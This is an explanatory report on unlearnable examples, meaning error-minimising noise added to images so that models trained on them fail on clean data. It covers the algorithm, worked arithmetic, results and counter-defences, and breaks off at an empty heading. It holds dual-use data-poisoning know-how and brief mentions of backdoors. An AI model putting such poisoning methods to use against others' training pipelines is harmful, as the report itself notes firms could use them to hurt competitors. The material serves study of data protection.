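# Error-minimising noise and unlearnable examples: how the image method works and whether it carries over to text

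## What is an unlearnable example, and whom is it meant to stop?

An unlearnable example is a photograph, text or other piece of data that its owner has altered before publishing it. People can use it like the original, but a machine-learning model trained on it does poorly on unaltered data. The term comes from Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *Unlearnable Examples*, added a layer of noise to each image that was too faint for people to see. Other researchers have since tried the same with text, where it is much less clear what a faint change would be.

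Suppose a woman posts portraits of herself on a social network and film reviews on a public website. A company's crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects both. The company uses the portraits to train a face-recognition system and the reviews to train a model that infers people's opinions from their writing. She posted them for people to look at and read, and nobody asked her whether they could be used for training. She is the *data owner* and the company is the *trainer*. *Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) lists political affiliation, age and gender among the things such models can predict about people who write online.

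Lawsuits and regulators respond to misuse after it occurs, but an owner can act only before the data enter a company's systems, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protections for images. Owners can set licences and instructions to crawlers in advance, but Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *TextCloak*, a paper on a system for protecting text, that these work only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey them. An unlearnable example does not depend on the operator's cooperation, because the protection is part of the data.

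### How a model learns

A neural network is a large arithmetic function whose behaviour depends on its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. The language model Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

To train a classifier, an engineer shows it inputs with their correct labels, such as a portrait with a name or a review with the word "positive". For each input, the classifier produces a probability for every possible label. The *loss* measures how far this prediction is from the correct label. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. This loss is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9, and it falls towards zero as p approaches 1.

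The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry tells how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. *Gradient descent* moves every parameter a small step the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − γ · ∇L

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the gradient of the loss and γ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The trainer repeats this update thousands or millions of times on successive batches of examples. An example whose loss is already close to zero has a gradient close to zero, so it hardly changes the parameters.

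The same calculation works on the input. With the parameters fixed, one can work out how the loss would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter, then alter the picture to raise or lower the loss. Huang and colleagues lower it, so their noise is called *error-minimising*.

A model can reach a low loss on its training examples without learning anything general, either by memorising them or by picking up some accident of how they were collected. Engineers therefore measure its accuracy on *test data* kept out of training. When the training data have been altered and the test data have not, this figure is called the *clean test accuracy*, and the data owner wants it to be low.

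A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In English, tokens are mostly whole words, but Jurafsky and Martin show a 12-word German title that splits into 27 tokens. The model represents each token by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that works like a position in space, with "sweet" near "honey" and further from "fried". A gradient can point in any direction from a word's position, but there is usually no other word at the spot it points to, which causes most of the difficulty in making text unlearnable.

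Language models also learn in stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, much of it from the web. Llama 3.1 405B was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. *Fine-tuning* trains the same model further on a smaller set of text for a particular purpose, such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The woman's reviews could be used in either stage. If they are used only in fine-tuning, the model has already learned a good deal about English and films by then.

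### What the data owner can and cannot do

Huang and colleagues assume that the data owner has full access to the data he or she wants to protect, but not to the rest of the trainer's collection. The owner can alter those data only once, before release, and cannot otherwise interfere with the training.

The main practical case proposed for unlearnable examples is face recognition. Someone uses a small set of face images to compute noise, then adds it to their own portraits before uploading them. A company collects these portraits along with thousands of other people's pictures and trains a face recognition model on all of them. The protection has worked if the model cannot identify that person from a later camera image without the noise.

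After release, everything is up to the trainer. Zhao and colleagues assume a strong one, who may choose any model and any method of fine-tuning, and who suspects that the corpus contains protected text. Such a trainer can paraphrase the text, train in a way that blunts small changes, or dilute the protected text with clean text from elsewhere. The one thing missing is the clean original. (Zhao and colleagues also test the extreme case in which some of the originals leak.)

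The owner never sees the trainer's model and so computes gradients on a *surrogate model*, one whose parameters the owner has. In the threat model of *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024), for instance, the owner has full access to a surrogate classifier but none to the classifiers the data are meant to disrupt. The approach depends on *transfer*, the hope that a change computed on one network will have a similar effect on another.

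Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, imagine the owner as a social media company rather than a private person. The company quietly alters all its users' pictures so that anyone who scrapes the site gets nothing useful. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) also starts from a dataset in which every image is protected. An owner who alters a whole dataset is in a much stronger position than one person among thousands. The owner can hope to ruin any model that relies on the dataset, while the individual can hope only that the model learns nothing about her, because the trainer has everyone else's clean data.

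Individuals would also find it harder to protect their data than some of the experiments suggest. Huang and colleagues computed one of their two forms of noise on the entire training set, which an ordinary user would not have, though they also tested noise computed on other datasets. Li and colleagues object more generally that the method assumes the user knows the model's architecture and has a batch of data, while real users publish one tweet at a time.

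### Two meanings of "black-box"

Many papers call the data owner's setting "black-box", but they do not all mean the same thing. Fowl and colleagues use it to mean that the owner does not know the architecture of the trainer's network (how its layers fit together), its starting parameters or its training routine. The trainer may not even have picked a model when the pictures go online. Zhang and colleagues use the word similarly, for a setting where the owner has only surrogate models.

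NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines "black-box" more broadly in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. A black-box attacker there knows little or nothing about how the system works but may be able to send it inputs and read its outputs. Many commercial language models are black boxes in this sense, because their makers keep the parameters private and offer access only through an app or a programming interface.

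The distinction matters because an owner can run trials on an existing model behind an interface, but not on a model that does not yet exist. Where the maker sells fine-tuning as a service, the owner can pay to fine-tune the model on protected text and see whether the protection works. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (Java, Shahid and Agarwal, 2024) reports such results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with private parameters.

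Both owners are in a *black-box setting*, which from here on means that the data owner knows neither the architecture nor the parameters of the trainer's model and cannot compute its gradients. An owner in this setting may also have access to the model's interface, but this helps less than it seems to, because the answers come from the model before it trains on the owner's data, and the protection has to work on the model after that training.

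Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual ranking of difficulty is reversed for unlearnable examples. Security research treats the white-box case as the severe test because full knowledge of the model gives the attacker every advantage. Here, full knowledge of the trainer's model would make the data owner's task easier, so the black-box case is the harder test. It is also the normal case.

### What counts as success

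Java and colleagues define unlearnability precisely enough to test. A dataset is unlearnable if and only if any model that trains on it learns the training data well but fails on clean test data, while the altered dataset keeps the meaning of the original. No experiment can test every possible model, so in practice researchers try a handful of architectures and report how well the protection works on each.

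Zhao and colleagues write the goal as two optimisations, one inside the other:

choose D̃ within C(D) to maximise L_eval(θ*), where θ* minimises L_train(θ; D̃)

D is the original corpus, D̃ is the altered one, and C(D) is the set of alterations that leave the text useful to its readers. The trainer looks for the parameters θ* that minimise loss on the altered corpus, and the owner wants those parameters to give a high loss on clean data. The owner would have to fully train a model to score even one candidate alteration exactly. Fowl and colleagues call the exact problem intractable for neural networks, and every practical method solves an easier problem instead.

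The model's good fit to the protected data helps hide the problem. If training visibly failed, the trainer would throw the data out, but when the loss falls smoothly, nothing looks wrong. Even a careful trainer could miss the problem by taking the test data from the same scraped collection, because those examples carry the same sort of alterations.

How badly a model trained on unlearnable examples must do on clean data depends on what it knew beforehand. Huang and colleagues aim for random guessing, which is 10% accuracy for ten equally common classes. That target is sensible for a network that starts with no knowledge. A pretrained language model can often tell a good review from a bad one without fine-tuning, so Java and colleagues compare its accuracy before and after fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues require only that the trainer gain little from the corpus. This weaker goal may be more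 realistic for large models, since a small set of reviews is unlikely to erase their knowledge of English.

People, meanwhile, should not notice the change. A protected selfie must still work as a profile picture, so Huang and colleagues limit how much any one pixel may change. They set this limit, called the *perturbation budget* and written ε, at 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Text has no such scale, so Java and colleagues ask that the meaning and the labels stay the same. This is a weaker requirement, since a reader can see an added word even when it changes nothing important.

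### Neighbouring techniques

An *adversarial example* is an input, such as a photograph, with a small change that makes a model already in use give the wrong answer, even though the model trained on normal data. The change is error-maximising, meaning that it increases the loss. An unlearnable example takes effect earlier, during training.

A *backdoor* enters through the training data and makes the model respond in a chosen way whenever an input contains a certain trigger, such as a small square of white pixels. The model still works normally on all other inputs, which is why Huang and colleagues reject backdoors as a way to protect data.

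*Differential privacy* is a property of the training procedure. The trainer adds carefully measured randomness so that the finished model depends very little on any one person's record. Since the trainer has to do this, the method requires users to trust those who collect their data, as Li and colleagues note.

*Machine unlearning* removes the influence of particular examples from a model that has already learned from them, whereas unlearnable examples are meant to prevent that learning. Zhao and colleagues note that unlearning needs the developer's cooperation and access to the model, and that it may damage knowledge the model should keep.

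An unlearnable example works most like *data poisoning*, the deliberate corruption of somebody's training data, and especially like an availability attack, which lowers a model's accuracy across the board. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds that they differ mainly in intent, since the owner wants to protect data and the poisoner wants to do harm. The survey also acknowledges that a firm could use the same technique merely to hurt its competitors. Unsurprisingly, given this similarity, papers disagree about which party is the attacker.

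| Work | Name for the party that alters the data | Name for the party that trains on them |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | defender | no fixed name |
| Fowl and colleagues | poisoner, sometimes attacker | victim |
| *Unlearnable Clusters* | protector | hacker |
| Java and colleagues | data owner | model owner |
| Zhang and colleagues | protector | adversary |
| Zhao and colleagues | data owner, or defender | unauthorised trainer, or attacker |

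In one paper "attacker" means the person who alters the pictures, and in another it means the company that scrapes them. From here on, this report calls them the "data owner" and the "trainer", whatever terms a paper uses, because these names describe only what each party does.

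## How is error-minimising noise computed?

A few researchers have tackled the data owner's exact problem, which requires a fully trained model to score each candidate noise. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao and colleagues, 2021) reports that one such method, L2C, took more than five days on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. Huang and colleagues solve an easier problem instead, and their method took about 27 minutes on the same dataset, according to *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026).

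### The objective

Huang and colleagues look for the noise and the surrogate's parameters that together bring the training loss as low as possible:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ min_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is an image, y is its label, δ is the noise, f_θ is the surrogate with parameters θ, and L is the cross-entropy loss. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε keeps the change to every pixel value within the perturbation budget ε. The inner minimum is the lowest loss that noise within this budget can achieve on one image while the surrogate stays fixed. E is the average over the images, and the outer minimum is over the surrogate's parameters.

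Huang and colleagues' printed equation has δ under both the inner and the outer minimum. The outer δ must be a mistake, because their text describes the outer step as finding θ. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) and *Going Grayscale* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) both write θ there.

The formula resembles the one for *adversarial training*, a way of making models resistant to adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write that one as a min-max problem:

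min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In adversarial training, the inner step changes each image to raise the loss as much as possible, and the outer step trains the model to lower the loss on the changed images. In Huang and colleagues' version, both steps lower the same loss. Minimising over the noise δ and then over the model parameters θ gives the same answer as minimising over both at once, so the problem is a single joint minimisation, which the algorithm carries out by alternating between δ and θ.

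This objective does not include clean data, and Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) point out in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that it does not reflect the noise's true influence on clean test data. Some of its solutions give no protection. If the surrogate learned to recognise every training image perfectly without any noise, the loss would be near zero, as the objective requires, and the owner would publish the original images. Whether the method yields useful noise therefore depends on how the search proceeds, particularly on how much the surrogate learns along the way.

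### The algorithm

Huang and colleagues use ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, as the surrogate. They compute separate noise for each image as follows.

1. Take a batch of images, add each image's current noise, and update θ by one ordinary step of gradient descent. Do this for M batches.
2. Keep θ fixed. Go through all the images and adjust each one's noise in T small steps, each of which should lower the surrogate's loss on that image.
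3. Measure how often the surrogate misclassifies the noised training images. If this error rate is below a threshold λ, stop. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Both the noise and the surrogate carry over from one round to the next. (*Going Grayscale* describes the surrogate as starting from scratch in each round, but Huang and colleagues' algorithm has no such restart.)

Step 2 uses *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. Write x′ for the noised image. Each step computes

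x′_(t+1) = Π_ε( x′_t − α · sign(∇_x L(f_θ(x′_t), y)) )

The gradient ∇_x L has one entry for each pixel value, and the sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1. The algorithm then changes each pixel value by α in the direction that would lower the loss, which is down if the sign is +1 and up if it is −1. If a value ends up more than ε from the original, the *projection* Π_ε moves it back to the edge of the allowed range.

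With ε at 8/255 and α at a tenth of that, each step moves a pixel value by 0.8 on the brightness scale of 0 to 255. A value that began at 120 must stay between 112 and 128. If a step would take it from 112 to 111.2, the projection puts it back at 112. Twenty steps of 0.8 add up to 16, enough to cross the whole range, so a later round can completely reverse the noise from an earlier one.

Taking the sign of the gradient discards information about which pixels matter most, but it suits a limit that applies to each pixel value separately. Changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so there is no reason to take smaller steps on the less important ones. The sign also keeps the steps from shrinking as the loss and its gradient approach zero.

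Huang and colleagues compute the noise with the formula that Mądry and colleagues use to raise the loss, but with a minus sign in place of the plus so that the loss falls. Fu and colleagues write both cases as one formula with a factor c, which is 1 for maximising the loss and −1 for minimising it.

Later methods have kept much of this procedure. In *DiffUE* (2026), for example, the owner adds noise to a compact encoding of the image, and a second network rebuilds the picture from it, so the changes affect the image's content rather than individual pixels. The method still alternates between updating the noise and training the surrogate, and stops when the error rate falls below λ.

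### A worked example

A simple classifier shows how changes too faint to see can bring the loss almost to zero. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Suppose a linear classifier decides whether an image shows a bird or a truck. It multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results to get a score. The probability it gives to "bird" is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so when the right answer is "bird" the loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)).

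Say the clean image, which shows a bird, has a score of 0. The classifier is undecided, with a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. Now add noise at the full budget. Wherever the weight is positive, raise the pixel value by 8/255, and wherever it is negative, lower it by 8/255. Each change raises the score by 0.1 × 8/255, which is about 0.003. On its own, one such change would reduce the loss only from 0.693 to 0.692. All 3,072 together raise the score by

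3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 ≈ 9.6

and the loss falls to about 0.00007.

PGD would get there in ten steps:

| PGD steps | Change to each pixel value (out of 255) | Score | Loss | Gradient compared with the clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.323 | about 1/2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.93 | 0.136 | about 1/4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.82 | 0.008 | about 1/60 |
| 10 | 8 | 9.64 | 0.00007 | about 1/7,700 |

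After the tenth step every value is at the edge of its range, and further steps change nothing.

The last column is about learning. For this classifier, the gradient for each weight is −(1 − p) times the matching pixel value, where p is the probability of the correct answer. The value of 1 − p is 0.5 on the clean image and about 0.000065 on the noised one. The pixel values barely differ between the two, so an update from the noised image would move the weights several thousand times less than an update from the clean one.

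Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect. If each pixel value were raised or lowered by 8/255 with equal probability, about half the changes would raise the score and half would lower it, so the score would typically move by only about 0.17 in either direction. Error-minimising noise raises it by 9.6 because every change has the same sign as the weight it is multiplied by.

This arithmetic comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which uses it to explain why tiny changes can fool a classifier. If the average size of a weight is m and there are n input values, the best noise within the budget shifts the score by ε · m · n. The limit on each value, ε, stays the same however large the input is, so an image with four times as many values would get four times the shift if the average weight size were the same.

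The surrogate is a deep network rather than a linear classifier, so the best direction for one pixel depends on the others and changes as the image changes. PGD therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Some pixels are also too dark or too bright to move the full distance. But Goodfellow and colleagues argue that ordinary networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur, because their designers build them that way to make them easier to train.

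A more serious difference from the real situation is that the example has the same weights that were used to choose the noise. The trainer's network starts with different weights, so its loss on the protected images is not close to zero at first. The loss falls quickly once training begins, and researchers disagree about what the network learns during that time.

### Why the surrogate trains only a little

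Huang and colleagues state that the training of θ has to be limited. On CIFAR-10 they set M to 10, so the algorithm updates the surrogate ten times before updating the noise. With a common batch size of 128, ten updates use 1,280 images, less than 3% of the training set.

At this stage the surrogate has learned very little about birds or trucks, and its loss on the images is high. The noise steps push each image towards whatever patterns the surrogate happens to associate with the image's label. In the next ten updates, the surrogate trains on images that carry these patterns and relies on them more, which makes it easier for the following noise steps to lower the loss further. If the surrogate trained for much longer between noise steps, it would learn to recognise the objects themselves, and the loss would fall without help from the noise.

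Tao and colleagues provide some evidence of what happens at that extreme. One of their methods starts with a classifier that has finished training on clean images, then changes each image by up to 8/255 per pixel value to lower this classifier's loss as much as possible. This amounts to Huang and colleagues' inner step without the alternation. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images reached 61.35% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 94.62% after training on unaltered images. With the alternating method, accuracy was 24.47% in *Going Grayscale* and 19.93% in Lu and colleagues' test. These numbers come from different experiments, but the gap is large.

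This is probably because a trained classifier relies on features that distinguish birds from trucks. Changes that reduce its error strengthen those features, so a network trained on the changed images learns features that are partly genuine. Tao and colleagues proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that exaggerating faint but genuine features harms the resulting classifier, though less than reversing them does.

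Limiting training seems to matter less when all images of a class share the same noise. Tao and colleagues also computed one helpful pattern for each class from an already trained classifier. Accuracy on clean images then fell to 13.58%, close to the 10% of random guessing.

At the opposite extreme, van Vlijmen and colleagues leave the surrogate untrained, with its random starting parameters, as described in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (Liu, Wang and Gao, 2024). Van Vlijmen's group conjectured that even a random network links images to labels in some arbitrary way that the noise can exploit. Liu, Wang and Gao object that this has no theoretical guarantee.

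### One noise for each image, or one for each class

Huang and colleagues compute the noise in two forms. *Sample-wise* noise is different for every image, as in the procedure above. *Class-wise* noise is a single pattern shared by all images with the same label. The gradient steps from all the images in a class update this one pattern, so it lowers the loss across the class rather than on one particular image.

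Huang and colleagues published their code, and its settings for CIFAR-10 show how much smaller the class-wise problem is:

| | Sample-wise | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of noise patterns | 50,000 | 10 |
| Noise values to compute | 153.6 million | 30,720 |
| Budget ε | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Step size α | 0.8/255 | 0.8/255 |
| PGD steps T | 20 | 1 |
| Surrogate updates M | 10 | 10 |
| Stopping error rate λ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
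| Cost, compared with a normal training run | about 60% | about 10% |

The search for sample-wise noise ends when the surrogate classifies more than 99% of the noised images correctly, and the search for class-wise noise ends at 90%. The class-wise search uses only a subset of the training data.

Nearly all the computation for sample-wise noise goes into the PGD steps. One round needs 20 gradient calculations for each of the 50,000 images, about as much work as 20 passes through the training set. A normal run on CIFAR-10 might take 60 to 100 passes, so a total of 60% of that computation allows only two or three rounds. If that estimate is right, the surrogate gets no more than a few dozen updates in the whole search.

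Class-wise noise is convenient for someone who posts photographs of herself. In face recognition each person is a class, so she could compute one pattern and add it to every portrait, including future ones. But because the same pattern appears in every picture, it is easier to find and remove, so *Going Grayscale* deals only with sample-wise noise.

The alternating search is faster than many of its successors. On CIFAR-10, Liu, Chen and Zhang measured about 1,650 seconds for Huang and colleagues' method and more than 54,000 seconds (15 hours) for the version by Fu and colleagues, which adds a third level of optimisation so that the noise can withstand adversarial training. Liu, Chen and Zhang's own method took 40.5 seconds. It uses a linear classifier as the surrogate, much like the worked example, and trains it before computing the noise instead of alternating between the two. Deep networks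 trained on the protected images still did badly on clean ones, so the surrogate can be much simpler than the model it stands in for.

### What the method needs from a model

The surrogate can be very simple, but the method still relies on several properties of image classifiers that other models may lack, so it may not be easy to apply to other kinds of data.

Computing the noise requires the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value. With access to the surrogate's parameters, one backward pass gives all 3,072 entries for an image. Someone who could only send images to a model and read its loss would have to change the input values one at a time, which would take more than 3,000 queries per image for a single PGD step. Twenty steps for each of 50,000 images would take about three billion queries. The data owner avoids this by computing the noise on a surrogate and hoping that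 it also works against other models. For images it often does, although this depends on the choice of surrogate. In *Going Grayscale*, noise computed on a multi-layer perceptron, a basic type of network not designed specifically for images, also worked against convolutional networks, which are, but noise computed on convolutional networks did not work against perceptrons.

The input also has to be continuous, or close to it. PGD changes a pixel value by 0.8 at a time, and each intermediate result is a valid picture that the surrogate can process. Most image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving the picture rounds each value, but this changes it by at most 0.5, which is small compared with the noise budget of 8. Words have no such scale between them, so methods for text have to search among substitute words.

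The loss also depends on a label, so the owner has to know or guess how the trainer will label the data. Noise that lowers the loss for "bird" may do nothing if the trainer's categories are "animal" and "vehicle". This is easiest when the label is a person's name and hardest when the trainer has not yet decided how to use the data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearnable data and machine unlearning, describes a method that needs no labels. It groups images into clusters and moves each image towards the centre of a different cluster.

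Finally, the owner needs a batch of images, all available at the same time. One photograph is not enough to train even a weak surrogate, which needs examples from several classes to associate patterns with labels. Liu, Wang and Gao note that an owner who keeps receiving new pictures has to rerun the whole search repeatedly, and that a few new clean images can undo the protection.

Their solution is to train a second network, a *generator*, which takes an image and outputs noise for it. The generator's final layer squeezes its output into the range from −1 to 1 and then multiplies it by ε, so the noise stays within the budget without clipping. Once trained, the generator can protect a new image in a single pass. It still worked when they trained it on a relatively small share of the dataset, but someone has to collect that share and train the generator first.

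## How well does the noise protect images, and what defeats it?

Huang and colleagues tested their noise by adding it to a whole training set, training a network on the result and measuring its clean test accuracy. They used four datasets: CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten; SVHN, photographs of house numbers; and 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks that trained on the protected images were a new ResNet-18, the same design as the surrogate, and three networks of other designs. On CIFAR-10 their accuracy was:

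| Network | Unaltered images | Sample-wise noise | Class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | about 95% | 19.9% | 16.4% |
| ResNet-50 | about 94% | 18.9% | 13.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | about 95% | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| VGG-11 | about 91% | 29.0% | 16.9% |

The noise also worked against networks unlike the surrogate and remained effective on the harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from about 71% to 14.8% with sample-wise noise and 4.0% with class-wise noise. On the ImageNet classes, class-wise noise reduced it from 76.5% to 2.7%, although Huang and colleagues had doubled the noise budget to 16/255.

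Even noise within the usual budget of 8/255 may be visible. Huang and colleagues took that figure from earlier research on adversarial examples, which treated changes of that size as invisible. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) disputes this, citing its own sample images, and halves the budget to 4/255.

Other kinds of noise did worse in the 2021 tests. Random noise that differed from image to image hardly affected training. One random pattern per class stopped the network from learning, but only after about 15 passes through the data, so a trainer with some clean images to check against could stop early and keep a useful model. Class-wise error-maximising noise had the same weakness, though early stopping recovered only 50% accuracy. With error-minimising noise, accuracy stayed below 23% throughout training. Huang and colleagues concluded that no other sample-wise noise worked, but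 Fu and colleagues later measured 22.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the error-maximising noise of Fowl and colleagues, which pushes each image towards a chosen wrong class.

Huang and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 with class-wise noise computed on a different dataset, using ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They matched each CIFAR-10 class to a similar-looking ImageNet class, so they added hummingbird noise to the birds, zebra noise to the horses and ox noise to the deer. Three networks trained on the result ended at around 10% accuracy, although they learned some useful features in the first pass through the data.

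Image owners working independently would produce different noise for the same class. Huang and colleagues simulated this by making two sets of class-wise noise and giving each image one of them at random. Accuracy rose only from 16.4% to 25.4%, so the protection still worked, at least with two sets.

### When only some of the data carry noise

In all these tests every training image carried noise, which would rarely happen outside a laboratory. Huang and colleagues therefore protected a random share of CIFAR-10 and left the rest clean. For comparison, they trained a second ResNet-18 on the clean images alone. The results for sample-wise noise were:

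| Share of images protected | Trained on all images | Trained on the clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | no clean images |

Protecting 80% of the images hardly harms the trainer. The model still reaches 86.85% accuracy, slightly more than if the trainer had discarded the protected images. The noise removes most of the value of the protected images without making the other images less useful.

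This means that one person's protected photographs add little to the model, whether or not other people protect theirs. At 80% protection, the 40,000 protected images raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, about a quarter of the 10.7 points they would have added without noise. At 20% protection the fraction was about half, but the differences there are around one point or less and could be partly chance.

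Newer kinds of noise have the same weakness. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) tested three of them with 95% of CIFAR-10 protected, leaving 2,500 clean images. Accuracy was between 75.6% and 84.2%. An owner who alters a whole dataset therefore has to make sure almost no clean copies get out.

Some papers claim that the protection can survive a mix of clean and protected data. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) describes a method meant to work even when a fifth of the data are clean, a share that researchers had generally thought enough to cancel the protection. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that a network trained on a clean half of the training set reached 91.16% accuracy, but only 69.68% when protected examples were added. If that holds up, protected data can make a model worse,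 not just fail to improve it, though a trainer who could recognise the protected images would then simply delete them.

### One class, or one person

Protecting a random 80% of CIFAR-10 still leaves about a thousand clean pictures of every class, but the results are quite different when the noise covers every picture of one class. Huang and colleagues added noise to all the training images of birds and left the other nine classes clean. With class-wise noise, the network misclassified almost all the clean test pictures of birds. It did not start mistaking other things for birds, and its accuracy on the other classes barely changed. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) repeated the experiment with a newer noise, and accuracy on birds fell to nearly 0%, as it had with Huang and colleagues' 2021 noise.

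This case matters to people who post portraits, because each person is a separate class in a face-recognition system. Huang and colleagues tested it on WebFace, a collection of photographs of 10,575 people, and chose 50 of them at random to protect. They computed the noise using pictures of 100 other people from a different collection. They trained a recognition network on all 10,575 people, with noise on the photographs of the protected 50. On new, clean photographs, the network recognised the protected people 16% of the time and everybody else 86% of the time.

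That is the best evidence that the method could help an individual, but it assumes all her training photographs carry noise. If friends post clean pictures of her, or old ones are still online, the partial-protection results suggest the network could learn her face from those.

The study also found a more basic limit, which affects the many face systems that use a *feature extractor* instead of classifying people. A feature extractor is a network that turns any face into a list of numbers, and the system decides that two pictures show the same person if their lists are similar enough. Huang and colleagues measured how well this works with the AUC, the probability that the system rates a random matching pair as more alike than a random non-matching pair. Guessing gives 0.5. When all of WebFace carried noise, the AUC was 0.532, compared with 0.9975 after clean training. But when only the 50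 people's pictures carried noise, the system could still match their faces well, though a little less well than other people's.

A face-recognition network learns to compare faces in general, and it can learn this from anyone's photos. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 2,622 people were enough to train a good feature extractor, about a quarter of the number in WebFace. Someone who protects only her own portraits therefore cannot prevent a company from building such a network, and once it exists, the company can compare pictures of her without training on any of them.

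### What a trainer can do about it

Engineers routinely shift, crop, flip and rotate training images to give the network more variety. In the main tests, the noise still worked after these changes. Huang and colleagues then tried four stronger kinds of alteration, and *Mixup* weakened the protection most. It blends two random training images, and their labels, in the same proportions. Networks trained with Mixup reached 58.5% accuracy when the training images had sample-wise noise, but only 17.6% when they had class-wise noise. Blending probably scrambles patterns that differ in every image, while a pattern shared by a whole class stays recognisable, though weaker.

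Adversarial training, which changes each image to raise its loss before the network learns from it, is much more effective. Huang and colleagues reported that it restored accuracy to about 85%. Tripling the noise budget to 24/255 only reduced this to 79%. Fu and colleagues tested how large the trainer's changes have to be. The *radius* in their table is the most that the trainer may alter any pixel value, and a radius of 0 means ordinary training. The owner's budget is always 8/255, and all the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

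| Trainer's radius | Unaltered images | Error-minimising noise | Fu and colleagues' robust noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 13.2% | 27.1% |
| 1/255 | 93.7% | 22.1% | 28.2% |
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 71.4% | 30.7% |
| 3/255 | 90.9% | 87.7% | 35.8% |
| 4/255 | 89.5% | 88.6% | 48.2% |

At a radius of 4/255, half the owner's noise limit, the original noise gives almost no protection. On CIFAR-100, a radius of 1/255 was enough to defeat it, and the network scored 71.5% on protected images and 71.9% on clean ones. Error-minimising noise makes the loss low at the published image. The trainer's changes move the image to a point where the loss is high again, so the network gets a substantial gradient and learns. This takes extra computation and, as the second column shows, lowers accuracy by about five points compared with ordinary training on clean data.

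### Noise that allows for adversarial training

Fu and colleagues responded by including the trainer's changes in the owner's calculation:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ min_δu max_δa L(f_θ(x + δu + δa), y) ], subject to ‖δu‖∞ ≤ ρu and ‖δa‖∞ ≤ ρa

The owner adds noise δu, of size at most ρu, to an image. A trainer can then change the noised image by at most ρa, and δa is the change that raises the loss most. The owner looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after that change, which is a *min-min-max* problem.

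The noise works only if ρu, the limit on the owner's changes, is larger than ρa, the limit on the trainer's. If the two are equal, the trainer can choose δa = −δu, which cancels the noise and gives back the clean image. No noise the owner picks can then bring the maximum loss over δa below the loss on the clean image. The owner's changes must also stay too small for people to notice.

Fu and colleagues put one PGD search inside another. For every small step of the owner's noise, the algorithm first runs PGD in the opposite direction to find the trainer's worst change, then computes the gradient at that point. It also averages the gradients over random transformations of the image, such as those used in ordinary data augmentation. Against a trainer with a radius of 2/255, noise computed with this averaging held accuracy to 25.4%, while noise computed without it gave almost no protection, allowing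 91.7%.

The last column of the table shows noise that Fu and colleagues computed for a radius of 4/255. It is an improvement, but 48% accuracy is still far above random guessing. An owner who uses it to defend against adversarial training gets weaker protection against ordinary training (27.1% accuracy, compared with 13.2% for the original noise). The protection depends on the network too. The noise came from a ResNet-18, and a DenseNet-121 trained adversarially on the protected images reached 81.5%, compared with 83.3% on clean ones. The noise also does not solve the problem of partial protection. With 80% of CIFAR-10 protected and a trainer's radius of 4/255, accuracy was 88.1%, nearly nine points more than the clean images alone gave, so the network was learning from the protected images.

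### Cleaning the images first

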